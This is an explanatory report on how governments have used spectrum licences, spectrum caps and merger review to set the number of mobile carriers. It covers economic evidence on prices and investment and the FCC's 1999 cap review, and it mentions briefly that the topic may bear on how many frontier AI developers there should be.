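# Spectrum caps and merger review as tools for setting the number of mobile carriers, and what they suggest for frontier AI

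## How spectrum licences let governments choose the number of carriers

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies used for wireless communication, and governments decide who may transmit on it. Because a mobile network cannot run without spectrum, this power also gives governments a large say in how many networks a country has. In the 1980s the United States and Britain set the number directly by issuing only two licences in each area. Since the 1990s governments have mostly influenced it indirectly, by limiting how much spectrum a company may hold, reserving some for newcomers, and reviewing mergers. Most of the debate today is about whether a country should have three networks or four. A similar debate has started about the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, with some people wanting fewer developers and others wanting more. The mobile industry offers an unusually long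 record of governments deliberately trying to set the number of companies in a market.

### Spectrum, licences and networks

Engineers measure frequency in hertz, or cycles per second, and most mobile networks use frequencies between about 600 megahertz (MHz, millions of hertz) and 4 gigahertz (GHz, billions of hertz). They also use hertz to measure how much spectrum a company has. For example, an American licence of the 1990s covering 1850 to 1865 MHz and 1930 to 1945 MHz gave a company 30 MHz, with 15 MHz for phones to send on and 15 MHz for them to receive on.

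If two networks transmit on the same frequency in the same place, phones cannot separate the signals. Signals on neighbouring frequencies can also interfere, so regulators keep a minimum separation between users (Moore 2013, *Spectrum Policy in the Age of Broadband*, a report for the US Congress). They usually prevent interference with exclusive licences, each of which allows only one holder to transmit on stated frequencies in a stated area. The holder may use the spectrum but does not own it. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues these licences to companies, while a separate agency manages the frequencies that the federal government uses.

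Some frequencies, such as those used for Wi-Fi, are open to everyone. But the rules keep Wi-Fi transmitters weak and do not protect users from each other's interference, so a signal covers only an area about the size of a house. A company could serve a campus this way, but it needs licensed spectrum to serve a country. Money and engineering cannot remove that need, because transmitting on somebody else's frequencies is illegal and nobody can make more of them. A new carrier has to win a licence from the government or acquire the use of one from a company that already has it.

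Frequencies also differ in their uses. Low-band spectrum, below 1 GHz, travels far and passes through walls, so a company can cover the countryside with relatively few masts. Mid-band spectrum, from 1 GHz to roughly 6 GHz, fades sooner, but there is much more of it, and it carries the heavy data traffic in cities. A company with only mid-band spectrum would need many more masts to cover the same territory, so two companies with equal megahertz may be far from equal competitors. Low-band spectrum is also scarce, because new supply usually appears only when another user gives it up. Moore recounts that the American 700 MHz band became available in 2009, after television stations had finished switching to digital broadcasting and returned their analogue frequencies.

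Governments have chosen licence holders in several ways. The FCC at first held comparative hearings, nicknamed beauty contests, in which officials weighed rival applications. It then tried lotteries, and in 1993 Congress gave it the power to hold auctions. Under each method, the regulator first decides how many licences to divide the band into, which limits how many winners there can be.

A carrier, or mobile network operator, runs its own mobile network on spectrum it is licensed to use. Virtual operators (MVNOs) have no radio network, so they buy capacity wholesale from a carrier and sell it under their own name. The Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), which brings together the EU's national telecoms regulators, counts 62 virtual operators in the United Kingdom and reports in *Europe's Telecom Reality Check* (2026) that they serve about a fifth of the British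 market. Virtual operators can put pressure on retail prices, but they depend on carriers for wholesale terms and network quality. Regulators count only carriers when they debate whether a market should have three or four operators.

### Two licences per market

The FCC assigned the first American licences for cellular telephone service in 1983, under what became known as the duopoly rule. *Cutting the Cord*, a 1999 law-journal comment by Beckwith, quotes the White House's Council of Economic Advisers as saying that one licence in each market went to the established local telephone company and the other to a competitor with no ties to it. Each market was a metropolitan or rural area, so the carriers differed from place to place, but every market had two. A third company could enter a market only by buying one of them.

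*Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* (Parker and Röller, 1994) describes the reasoning behind the rule. Spectrum was scarce, so the FCC thought there was room for only two networks. Governments typically regulate the prices of a natural monopoly, but the FCC left prices unregulated because it believed that two firms would compete hard enough to prevent collusive pricing. Parker and Röller tested that belief with data from the American markets, which were unusually well suited to the test because the government had set the number of firms and the boundaries of each market. Economists normally have to estimate or argue about both.

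A simple textbook model gives benchmarks for judging carriers' prices. In the model, the price per minute falls steadily as more minutes are sold, P = a − bQ, where Q is the total number of minutes, and each minute costs the carriers c. Under full competition the price falls to c. If two carriers each choose how much to sell, taking the other's choice as given and without cooperating, the price settles at c + (a − c)/3. If they act together as a monopolist, it is c + (a − c)/2. With a at 100 cents and c at 10 cents (made-up figures), the three prices are 10, 40 and 55 cents. A price of 40 would mean that customers were paying 30 cents more per minute because there were only two carriers. Any price above 40 would mean that the carriers were also limiting competition with each other to some degree.

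Parker and Röller built a statistical model of demand, costs and conduct to find where the American carriers stood on such a scale. In the 1994 version, they found that prices were significantly above both the competitive level and the level of a non-cooperative duopoly, and that lower prices would bring large gains. On this evidence, the FCC's belief was wrong. The estimate depends on the model, because outsiders cannot observe a carrier's marginal cost and have to infer it. The study also found that conduct varied a good deal across markets and carriers, though every market had two licences. Parker and Röller (1997), the version that the RAND Journal of Economics published, examined what might explain the variation.

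Two things stood out, cross-ownership and multimarket contact. Cross-ownership meant that companies that should have been rivals held stakes in each other's businesses, and a carrier has less reason to undercut a competitor in one city if the two are partners in another. Multimarket contact meant that the same two companies faced each other in many cities at once, and both knew that a price cut in Chicago could bring retaliation in a dozen other places. *Multimarket Contact and Price Coordination in the Cellular Telephone Industry* (Busse, 2000) examined how firms in this position coordinate in practice, a question that earlier work had mostly left open.

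These explanations make the finding less simple than "two is too few". The FCC chose the number of licences, but it also let companies collect licences across many cities and take shares in one another, which appears to have made the effects of licensing only two carriers worse. There is also a theoretical objection to drawing any general rule about duopolies. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, economists have thousands of models of markets with few firms, and none reliably predicts what a particular pair will do. In one of the oldest, the Bertrand model, two firms that compete on price alone can undercut each other all the way down to cost. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to prefer measurement to theory. In the one market Parker and Röller measured, prices stayed well above cost.

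Britain also began with two carriers. The government licensed Cellnet and Vodafone to operate nationally, and both opened for business in January 1985. British Telecom, the former state monopoly, owned most of Cellnet, so in Britain, as in the United States, the established telephone company competed with an outsider. New licences brought in a third carrier, One2One, in 1993 and a fourth, Orange, in 1994.

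Garcia-Vicente, Garcia-Swartz and Campbell-Kelly (2022), in *What do we know about duopolies?*, compared subscription prices in Britain, the United States, Sweden, Germany and Israel during the 1980s and early 1990s, covering moves from one carrier to two and later to three or more. The arrival of a second carrier affected prices much more in some countries than in others. The difference depended partly on how governments designed the beauty contests for the additional licences and partly on whether the two carriers expected further entry. The effect of expected entry makes intuitive sense, since a carrier that expects a third rival has a reason to sign up customers cheaply before it arrives. If so, a government's stated plans for future licences can affect prices before it issues them.

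A new supply of spectrum ended the American duopoly. In 1995 the FCC held its first auctions of licences for "personal communications services" (PCS), the digital mobile networks of the time, in frequencies around 1.9 GHz. It divided the band into six licences in each area. The winners built networks, and by 1998, Beckwith reports, 97 per cent of the largest trading areas had three or more competitors. Susan Ness, then an FCC commissioner, recalled in a 1999 speech that a call had commonly cost 50 or 75 cents a minute a few years before. She said rates fell by 25 per cent when the first PCS carrier arrived and kept falling as the fourth, fifth and sixth carriers entered.

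Ness was describing her own agency's policy and may have overstated its effect. Digital networks were also cheaper to run per call than competing analogue ones, so some of the fall would have come anyway. In its 1998 annual report, the FCC attributed only part of the fall to the entrants. Still, the timing fits what Parker and Röller had found. If duopoly prices had already been close to cost, a new rival would have had little room to cut them by a quarter.

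### Maximum and minimum numbers

More licences did not guarantee more carriers. The two established companies in each city could bid as well, and without some restriction they might have bought the new spectrum themselves. The FCC had seen this coming and in 1994 limited any one company to 45 MHz of mobile spectrum in an area. Rules of that type are the first of the tools that governments have relied on since:

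- A spectrum cap is a fixed limit on how much spectrum one company may hold in an area.
- A set-aside keeps some of the spectrum in an auction for certain bidders, usually new or smaller carriers.
- Merger review lets a competition authority or regulator forbid a deal between carriers, or attach conditions to it.

Governments have used these tools with two different aims, to set a maximum number of carriers or to protect a minimum. The early licences set a maximum, so under the duopoly rule only two companies could legally operate in Chicago. Later tools have mostly been used to protect a minimum. If no company may hold more than a third of the spectrum, at least three must hold it whenever all of it is in use, but the rule allows ten. A set-aside helps an additional firm enter. A merger prohibition stops four carriers from becoming three but doesn't affect whether a fifth enters.

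The FCC's duopoly rule limited the number of carriers to two. It also ensured that there would be two, by giving the second licence to a company with no ties to the telephone incumbent.

A maximum number of carriers is also easier to enforce than a minimum. A regulator can hold a maximum by refusing to issue another licence. A minimum depends on enough companies wanting to stay, because a licence permits a company to run a network but does not make the business profitable. Romania went from four carriers to three in 2025 when Telekom Romania left the market. *The recent Vodafone–Three merger*, by the telecoms consultancy Analysys Mason, finds that new fourth carriers outside Europe have generally struggled to reach a useful size or make a profit.

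Spectrum policy still limits the number of carriers, since a band split into too many pieces leaves each holder with too little to run a good network. But few governments now choose a low number and turn away everyone else, as the FCC did in 1983. This matters for AI because people who want fewer developers are asking for a maximum, while most of what regulators have learned since the mid-1990s is about keeping the number of carriers above a minimum.

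### Current carrier counts

Most rich countries have ended up with three or four carriers. The table's figures for non-European countries, and nearly all the virtual operators' shares, come from BEREC. The counts for EU countries come from *Efficient operator scale in European mobile markets* (Amaya, Bahia and Castells, 2026), a study by economists at the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. BEREC's draft table of March 2026 still lists four carriers for the United Kingdom, which is out of date because Vodafone and Three merged in 2025.

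| Country | Carriers | Virtual operators' share of the market | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | about 7% | Nationwide carriers only |
| Canada | 3 | about 13% | Regional carriers also operate in some provinces |
| Australia | 3 | about 11% | |
| Japan | 3 and a small fourth | about 17% | Rakuten, formerly a virtual operator, opened its network in 2020 |
| South Korea | 3 | about 17% | |
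| China | 3 and a small fourth | about 4% | The three large carriers are state-owned |
| United Kingdom | 3 | about 20% | Four until the Vodafone–Three merger of 2025 |
| Germany | 4 | about 20% | Three until 1&1 entered in 2023 |
| France | 4 | no figure | Three rivals have agreed to buy SFR |
| Italy | 4 | 8–10% | Iliad entered in 2018 |
| Spain | 3 | no figure | Four until Orange and MásMóvil combined in 2024 |
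| Romania | 3 | no figure | Four until Telekom Romania left in 2025 |

Amaya and colleagues list 28 European countries, excluding the United Kingdom. In 2010, 17 of them had three carriers and 11 had four. By 2025, 20 had three and eight had four. No country on the list had fewer than three or more than four in any of the years shown. The shift towards three has been slow, and some countries have added carriers. France gained a fourth in 2012, and Germany lost one in a merger and later gained another.

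Counts like these depend on which carriers qualify. Amaya and colleagues include a carrier only if it has reached a 5 per cent share of its market at some point. Analysys Mason counts a rise from three carriers to four in Belgium and Portugal by 2025, while Amaya and colleagues still count three in each, probably because the newcomers have not reached 5 per cent. Spain's count is also open to interpretation. As a condition of the 2024 deal, the merging companies had to give up spectrum to Digi, a virtual operator, and BEREC regards the result as four competitors at the retail level.

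Counts that use a threshold can also be used to support an argument. Connect Europe's *State of Digital Communications 2026* (2026), from the trade association of Europe's large telecoms companies, counts carriers with more than 500,000 subscribers and finds 44 in Europe, 8 in the United States, 4 each in Japan and China, and 3 in South Korea. The association presents the 44 as a sign of fragmentation. But a customer in Lyon can choose only among the French networks, so the national count matters for competition between carriers, and by that measure Europe looks much like everywhere else. The figure of 44 is also odd, since the countries in the GSMA study have 92 carriers between them. This suggests that Connect Europe counted a group such as Orange once, however many countries it operates in.

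France may be the next country where the number of carriers changes. On 6 June 2026 Bouygues Telecom, Orange and Iliad signed an agreement to buy SFR, the country's second-largest operator, for 20.35 billion euros and divide it among themselves (Hürriyet Daily News, *French telecom giants reach deal to buy ailing rival SFR*, 2026). Bouygues would take 42 per cent of the business, Iliad 31 per cent and Orange 27 per cent. In July the European Commission passed Iliad's part of the purchase to the French competition authority, which was already in talks with the other two buyers (Mann, *Competition watchdog to probe French telco merger*, 2026). The authority expects its review to take at least eighteen months (Telecompaper, *France to scrutinise takeover of SFR*), so France is likely to keep its four carriers into 2028 whatever the decision.

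## Deciding how many carriers to aim for

A regulator that can influence the number of carriers needs some idea of how many to aim for. An additional carrier usually lowers prices. It also builds another set of masts and another core network (the central equipment that routes calls and data), and it uses spectrum that the other carriers could have had. At some point, the costs of adding another carrier exceed the benefits. Economists disagree about where that point is, partly because they disagree about whose gains to count.

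### A worked example

The Cournot model, the textbook model used earlier for two carriers, also works for larger numbers. Suppose the price is 100 minus total sales, each unit of service costs 20 to supply, and each network costs a further 100 however much traffic it carries. With n identical carriers, each sells 80/(n + 1) units and the price is 20 + 80/(n + 1).

Customers gain when they pay less than they were willing to. Consumer surplus is the sum of those gains, which in this example is half the square of total sales. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the carriers' profits.

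| Carriers | Price | Total sales | Consumer surplus | Combined profits | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,222 | 2,644 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 36 | 64 | 2,048 | 624 | 2,672 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 | 389 | 2,611 |
| 6 | 31.4 | 68.6 | 2,351 | 184 | 2,535 |
| 7 | 30 | 70 | 2,450 | 0 | 2,450 |

Seven carriers exactly cover their costs, but with an eighth, all of them would lose money. Total surplus is highest with three carriers, though customers still gain from a fourth, which cuts the price from 40 to 36 and raises consumer surplus by 248. The carriers' combined profits fall by 276, so total surplus falls by 28.

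A regulator who counts everybody's gains equally would therefore choose three carriers, and one who counts only customers' gains would choose seven. Competition authorities mostly look at customers. *Market Structure, Investment, and Technical Efficiencies in Mobile Telecommunications* (Elliott, Houngbonon and colleagues, 2024) calls consumer surplus "currently the relevant barometer for antitrust policy". One objection is that profits also belong to people, including future pensioners, but many of a carrier's shareholders may live abroad, and a government may care more about phone bills than about dividends. In the example, deciding whose gains to count matters more than finding the exact peak, because total surplus changes by only 1 per cent between three carriers and four, while consumer surplus changes by 14 per cent.

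### Why too many companies may want to enter

The fourth carrier in the example sells 16 units. Twelve of those come from the other three carriers, which each drop from 20 units to 16, and only four are new. Customers value the new units at 38 each on average and they cost 20 each to supply, a gain of 72. The extra network costs 100, so total surplus falls by 28. But the fourth carrier earns a margin of 16 on each of its 16 units, or 256, and keeps 156 after paying for its network. It would therefore enter even though its entry lowers total surplus.

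N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston proved a general version of this result in 1986. They assumed that companies sell the same product at a price above marginal cost, and that each newcomer takes some sales from existing companies. Free entry then tends to produce too many companies, and never falls short of the best number by more than one. The result can reverse if newcomers offer something different, because customers benefit from the variety and newcomers cannot charge for all of that benefit. Mobile service varies somewhat between carriers. When the carrier Free entered the French market in 2012, for example, it sold cheap plans without the usual contract of a year or more.

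The theorem shows that a company's eagerness to buy a licence is poor evidence that the public needs another network. It does not show that any country has too many carriers, partly because it assumes free entry, and mobile carriers need licences.

The best number of carriers depends heavily on the fixed cost of a network. In the example, total surplus is highest with three carriers if a network costs between 72 and 156, and with four if it costs between 39 and 72. Regulators rarely know these costs precisely, and carriers' accounts can mislead them. Gratz (2026), in *Mobile network mergers and investment incentives*, cites industry estimates that building and upgrading networks takes 40 to 60 per cent of carriers' capital spending, and that spectrum auctions can take 30 to 50 per cent of it over a licence period. Duplicating masts is a real cost to society because it uses up steel and labour,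 but an auction payment only moves money from the carrier to the government, so a total-surplus calculation should leave it out.

### The cost of dividing spectrum

The worked example assumes that a network's quality doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. In practice, dividing customers and spectrum among more networks makes each one slower, for two reasons that Elliott and colleagues derive from engineering.

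First, radio signals weaken with distance, so a network works better when its customers live close to its masts. If four carriers share a town equally, each serves a quarter of the people in every street and can afford fewer masts per square kilometre than a single carrier serving them all. Elliott and colleagues call the single carrier's advantage an economy of density.

They call the other effect an economy of pooling. Phones request data at irregular moments, and requests queue when the network is busy. Suppose a network can handle 10 requests a second and receives an average of 8, arriving at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average request takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a second. Two such networks combined could handle 20 requests a second and would receive 16, so the average would fall to a quarter of a second. This improvement requires no new equipment, because each network's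 idle capacity can serve the other's customers.

In a policy brief for Bocconi University, Gros and Magliano argue that mobile has few economies of scale, because a carrier that covers more territory needs roughly proportionally more base stations. This is compatible with what Elliott and colleagues found, since the two arguments concern different kinds of growth. A French carrier that buys a Polish one gains territory and customers but has no more customers per mast in France, whereas two French carriers that merge do have more customers per mast. Claims about the small size of European carriers often confuse these two cases.

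Carriers can also share masts, or even spectrum, without merging, which would avoid some of the duplicated cost while keeping the companies separate. Gratz objects that a contract cannot anticipate every later decision about upgrades, so partners with different priorities may end up with a worse network than a single owner would build.

### Evidence on prices

A simple comparison of prices in three-carrier and four-carrier countries would not show how a fourth carrier affects prices. A mountainous country may have high costs, which would raise prices and deter entrants. Causation can also run the other way, since high prices attract entrants. A carrier with a very good network may also both charge more and win a larger share of the market.

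Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2017), in *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications*, tried to deal with these problems using data on 33 countries from 2002 to 2014, focusing mostly on the years from 2006. They measured prices by the cheapest bill available to light, medium and heavy users from the two largest carriers in each country. They then compared price changes in countries where the number of carriers changed with those in countries where it stayed the same. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between countries, such as mountains, and of trends that affect all of them, such as cheaper equipment.

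Some forms of reverse causation are still possible. A government might issue a new licence because prices had recently risen. But Genakos and colleagues argue that politics and accident decided most licence numbers. Sweden announced five third-generation licences and then cut the number to four, while Britain raised its number from four to five.

Genakos and colleagues found that one more carrier was associated with prices 8.6 per cent lower. Having four carriers instead of two or three was associated with prices 15.9 per cent lower. The estimate for five or more was smaller, at 7.9 per cent, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Entry had a larger effect than exit. A new carrier lowered prices by 9.3 per cent, while losing one raised them by only 4.3 per cent. Genakos and colleagues suggest that mergers often involved smaller carriers, and that authorities may have softened the mergers'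 effects with conditions.

Counting carriers ignores their size, so Genakos and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Four equal carriers give an HHI of 2,500 and three give 3,333. But market shares depend on prices, which brings back the problem of reverse causation. To address this, they used the fees that carriers charge each other for completing calls. Regulators often let newcomers charge higher fees than established carriers, which helped the newcomers grow. The gap in fees can be used to estimate how concentration affects prices if it affected large carriers' prices only by changing market shares. That assumption is plausible but hard to prove, since a large carrier might also pass on the cost of calling a newcomer's customers. The study controls for the level of the fees to reduce that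 risk.

On this method, going from four equal carriers to three would raise bills by 16.3 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7.9 to 24.7 per cent. Prices were falling by about 2.2 per cent a quarter at the time, so the increase would cancel a little under two years of that decline. The 16.3 per cent estimate may be too high for Europe. When Genakos and colleagues used only European countries, a rise of 640 points in the HHI went with a price increase of 6.6 per cent, about half of what the full sample implies.

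A later study for the European Commission, by the consultancy Lear and others, used data on 29 OECD countries from 2009 to 2019. Its mobile chapter is Sabatino (2024), *Price concentration studies. Mobile telecoms*. According to BEREC, the study found that one additional carrier was associated with a 7 per cent fall in average revenue per user (ARPU), which is a carrier's revenue divided by its number of customers. Lear and its partners estimated that having four carriers in every EU country would save about 800 million euros a year, or less than two euros for each person in the EU.

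Economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon object that ARPU is not a price, because it also rises when customers use more data or pay for a better network (Padilla, Small and colleagues, 2024, *Comments on the Mobile Telecoms Sections of the European Commission's Report*). Suppose a customer goes from paying 20 euros for 10 gigabytes to paying 22 euros for 20. ARPU has risen by 10 per cent, but the price of a gigabyte has fallen by 45 per cent. Price per gigabyte is also a flawed measure, because data use has grown so fast that the figure falls under almost any market structure, even a complacent monopoly.

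Fixed baskets of calls and data, like the ones Genakos and colleagues used, avoid the problem with ARPU and also show higher prices in more concentrated markets. But they leave out quality. Marc Lebourges, a regulation director at the French carrier Orange, pointed out in an article for the consultancy Oxera (2017) that baskets miss both faster networks and the extra data people use when it becomes cheaper. If larger carriers did provide better networks, comparing basket prices would overstate the harm from concentration.

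The main evidence against a price effect is the trade association's study of 29 European countries, in which Amaya and colleagues found no significant link between concentration and ARPU, revenue per megabyte or tariffs from 2018 on. In some of their calculations, the cheapest plans cost less in more concentrated markets. But before 2018, they found that ARPU and tariffs were higher where concentration was higher. They think competition changed once 4G became the main technology and carriers began to compete on network quality. That may be right, but the later period is also short and includes few changes in the number of carriers, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The cross-country comparisons therefore all show higher prices or ARPU where there were fewer carriers or more concentration up to about 2018, but there is much less evidence for the years since.

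Studies of individual mergers are more divided. Fruits, Hurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Mergers*, reviewed ten such studies and found that about half reported lower prices after the merger and half higher prices. Amaya and colleagues compared European countries that had mergers after 2010 with countries that did not, and estimated that the mergers lowered ARPU by about $1.50 a month.

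### Evidence on investment

Carriers have long argued that higher profits pay for better networks. A company with no rivals can neglect its network without losing customers, but one with very thin margins may never recover the cost of an upgrade. Investment might therefore be highest with a moderate number of carriers, a pattern economists call an inverted U. Orange (2021) describes how a merger can raise prices through market power and lower them through investment in better or cheaper networks. The net effect depends on how fast the technology is improving.

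Several studies report such a peak. Lebourges cites a study of 110 carriers from 2005 to 2012, in which investment per subscriber was highest when operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation was 37 per cent of revenue. European carriers were generally at 30 per cent or below. Amaya and colleagues put the peak at an HHI of 3,100 to 4,000, a range that includes markets with three equal carriers and some markets with four. For example, four carriers with 40, 35, 15 and 10 per cent of customers have an HHI of 3,150, so even on this evidence a country could reach the best range without a merger.

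Most of these results concern investment per carrier, which rises when the same total is split among fewer carriers. If four carriers spend 100 million euros each and three later spend the same total, the average rises by a third. Genakos and colleagues estimated that going from four equal carriers to three would raise investment per carrier by only 19.3 per cent, which means the three would together spend about 10 per cent less than the four had. When they estimated total investment directly, the results were too imprecise to show either a rise or a fall. They also filled gaps in their data by assuming that carriers with missing figures invested as much per customer as the rest.

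Later studies have not settled how the number of carriers affects investment. In the Lear study, one more carrier was associated with 10 per cent more national investment, but other methods in the same study showed no reliable link. Amaya and colleagues report that carriers in three-carrier markets have invested about 48 per cent more per connection since 2016. Their charts show investment of less than 5 dollars per connection for a single carrier and between 6 and 15 dollars for a whole country, so they may have divided each carrier's spending by all the connections in its country. If so, about 33 of the 48 percentage points would appear even if national spending were equal. Their annex shows no significant relationship between concentration and total investment, and no significant inverted U at the national level.

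On investment, Fruits and colleagues, whose review covered 18 studies in all, favored fewer carriers more firmly. They concluded that the best number for long-term investment appears in some studies to be three, though it might be four in a densely populated country and two in a sparsely populated one. One of their main sources, which covered 38 countries from 2004 to 2013, found the highest total investment with three carriers, but the difference from four was small and not statistically significant.

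Investment is only a rough guide to what customers get. Gratz argues that four carriers may spend more than three because they are building four copies of the same thing, so total investment could fall while networks improve. Measuring speed and coverage directly would be better. Amaya and colleagues report that downloads and uploads have been about 15 per cent faster in Europe's three-carrier markets since 2016. But these averages depend on which countries are in each group, and the gap shrank in 2025 when Britain and Romania went from four carriers to three and so joined the three-carrier group. In the paper's regressions, which control for some of the differences between countries, speeds peak at an HHI of about 3,300.

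This is reasonable evidence that a given amount of spending produces faster networks when fewer carriers share it, but there is much weaker evidence that fewer carriers will spend more in total.

### A model of the French market

Economists can't tell from cross-country averages whether a faster network is worth a higher bill, because that depends on how much customers value speed. Elliott and colleagues estimated this for France in October 2015, when it had four carriers. They used records of Orange's customers, speed tests, base station locations, local incomes and every carrier's published plans.

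In Elliott and colleagues' model, customers choose a plan and how much data to use based on price and speed, while carriers choose their prices and how densely to build base stations. Speed depends on spectrum, distance to the base stations and traffic, so a cheap plan that attracts many customers also slows the network. The researchers inferred the carriers' costs by finding those that would make the observed prices and networks the most profitable choice. They could then calculate what would happen with a different number of identical carriers.

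More carriers led to lower prices and slower downloads. Consumer surplus was highest with eight carriers and total surplus with four, the same kind of gap as in the worked example. Poorer customers preferred a larger number of carriers than richer customers did, because they were less willing to pay for speed. The benefit of having fewer carriers came mainly from pooling spectrum and customers, according to *Are mobile mergers good for consumers?* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Marc Ivaldi, one of the four economists. The economists also simulated mergers between pairs of the actual French carriers, without changing the masts, and every merger made customers worse off.

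Eight should not be taken as a target. Elliott and colleagues had put the best number for consumers at six in an April 2023 draft, so the estimate is sensitive to details of the model. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025 gives no best number. The data come from one country in the 4G era, and the model omits the risk that a few carriers will coordinate their prices, which would be a reason to want more of them. The finding that customers would prefer more carriers than total surplus justifies is probably more dependable than either figure, since it also follows from basic theory.

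The study had financial support from Orange, which would have an interest in a result favouring mergers. Such interests are common in this literature. Amaya and colleagues work for the carriers' trade association, and Fruits and colleagues for a research centre partly funded by telecoms companies. Gratz works for a consultancy that advises carriers, although she has also advised opponents of a mobile merger. On the other side, the European Commission commissioned the Lear study, and Valletti was its chief competition economist when the 2017 paper appeared. These interests are a reason to check what each study measured, but they don't reliably predict the results, as the French model's findings on mergers show.

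### "No magic number"

European officials have generally declined to name a target number of carriers. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, told the industry's annual congress in Barcelona that "there is no magic number of operators in each country", the journalist Cuesta reports. Carriers that want to merge can take encouragement from the lack of a four-carrier minimum, but Breton's statement doesn't make three the goal either.

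But in 2024 the Commission's competition staff drew on the Lear study and concluded that mobile consolidation tends to raise prices. They could not reliably identify benefits for investment in the parts of networks that users notice. BEREC sees no evidence that EU telecoms markets are inefficient for lack of scale. In the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Statement by six National Competition Authorities on the telecommunications market*, the authority's director general, Natalie Harsdorf, called for any mobile merger to be examined very carefully. None of this contradicts Breton, because an authority can believe that losing a carrier usually raises prices and still accept that a particular country would be better off with three.

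There are good reasons not to aim for the same number of carriers in every country. Fixed costs per customer are higher where people live far apart, and a count of carriers doesn't reflect differences in their strength. In the market with shares of 40, 35, 15 and 10 per cent, a merger between any two carriers would leave three. Merging the two smallest would raise the HHI from 3,150 to 3,450, while merging the two largest would raise it to 5,950 and create a company with three quarters of the market.

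A competition authority can manage without a target number of carriers, because it only judges the mergers that companies propose. A spectrum regulator has more reason to choose one, because its licences and caps affect how many carriers can compete whether or not it has a number in mind. Allowing too many carriers is also easier to correct than allowing too few. A fourth carrier that the market cannot support can later sell its network and spectrum to the others, although some of the money spent on building the network is lost. But if three carriers take all the spectrum, a fourth may have to wait years for the next band to become available.

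## Limiting how much spectrum one carrier may hold

A spectrum cap is the most direct way to stop a few carriers from taking all the spectrum. The number of carriers it protects depends on what share of the available spectrum each one may hold.

### The arithmetic of a cap

If no company may hold more than a share s of the spectrum, and companies hold all of it, there must be at least 1/s of them, rounded up. In 1994 the United States capped each company at 45 MHz of the 180 MHz covered by the rule in each area: 50 MHz of the original cellular spectrum, 120 MHz of PCS spectrum, and 10 MHz of specialised mobile radio (SMR), a dispatch service that Nextel had turned into a phone network. The cap was a quarter of the total, so it would take at least four companies to hold all of it.

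The FCC set out this calculation in *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999), its order on whether to loosen the cap. Omnipoint, a PCS carrier, had proposed a cap of 70 MHz, and a group of rural carriers had proposed 90 MHz. The table shows what each limit would have allowed if a few companies had bought the maximum. The HHI here uses shares of spectrum, not of customers.

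| Cap (MHz) | Minimum number of holders | Most concentrated division of 180 MHz | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 2,500 |
| 55 | 4 | 55, 55, 55, 15 | 2,870 |
| 60 | 3 | 60, 60, 60 | 3,333 |
| 70 | 3 | 70, 70, 40 | 3,519 |
| 90 | 2 | 90, 90 | 5,000 |

A 55 MHz cap still guarantees four holders, but the FCC pointed out that the fourth might have only 15 MHz, which would leave the market with three significant carriers. A regulator that wants four significant carriers therefore has to set the cap close to a quarter of the spectrum.

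A limit in megahertz also becomes stricter whenever the government releases more spectrum. If the FCC had added 90 MHz to the original 180 and kept the cap at 45 MHz, it would have needed six holders to use it all. A limit set as a share of total spectrum avoids this problem, but the regulator still has to decide which frequencies count toward the total.

### What counts as holding spectrum

A company could easily have avoided a cap that counted only the licences in its own name, so the FCC also counted a rival's spectrum if the company owned 20 per cent or more of that rival, shared officers or directors with it, or managed its pricing or services. Lending money to a rival did not count. Licences rarely covered identical territory, so the FCC added two holdings together when at least 10 per cent of the people in a PCS licence area also lived in the area served under the other licence.

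AT&T wanted the FCC to count only controlling stakes, because the 20 per cent rule made it harder to raise money. The FCC refused. A carrier that owns 30 per cent of a competitor recovers 30 cents of every dollar of profit that the competitor takes from it, so it has less reason to compete even if it does not control the competitor. Parker and Röller found that cross-ownership helped to explain high duopoly prices, which supports this concern. The FCC made one concession in 1999, when it raised the threshold to 40 per cent for passive institutional investors such as pension funds.

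A fixed limit can produce results that look petty. RCR Wireless News reported that the carrier BellSouth was half a megahertz over the cap because the FCC counted specialized mobile radio (SMR) spectrum used only for data. BellSouth asked for an exemption, took the FCC to court and lost. The appeals court accepted that a spectrum cap might need a firm line to work. Half a megahertz could hardly have affected competition in any city, but if the FCC had granted the exemption, the next applicant would have asked for a slightly larger one.

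### Why the FCC kept the cap in 1999

A 1996 law required the FCC to review its telecoms rules every two years and repeal or modify any that competition had made unnecessary. CTIA, the American mobile carriers' trade association, asked the FCC to stop enforcing the cap. By then some cities had as many as seven carriers. But the two original cellular companies still had about 86 per cent of subscribers nationally, and in the 25 largest markets the HHI, based on shares of customers, was between 2,569 and 4,511.

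Much of the argument was about whether a fourth carrier mattered. Economists working for the carrier Bell Atlantic found that prices dropped sharply when a third carrier entered a market and changed little with the fourth and fifth. The FCC preferred figures from the Yankee Group, a research firm, which showed prices also falling sharply when later carriers entered. In New York the average price per minute fell 18 per cent after the first PCS carrier arrived and another 30 per cent after the second. Neither set of figures is conclusive, because carriers were moving to cheaper digital equipment at the same time.

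The FCC also cited a 1973 model by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, in which the chance of a cartel is 100 per cent with up to four competitors, 22 per cent with five and about 1 per cent with six. The agency used the model to warn about mergers but did not endorse it as fully applicable to mobile service. Taken literally, the model implies that the 45 MHz cap was also too loose to prevent a cartel, since it guaranteed only four carriers.

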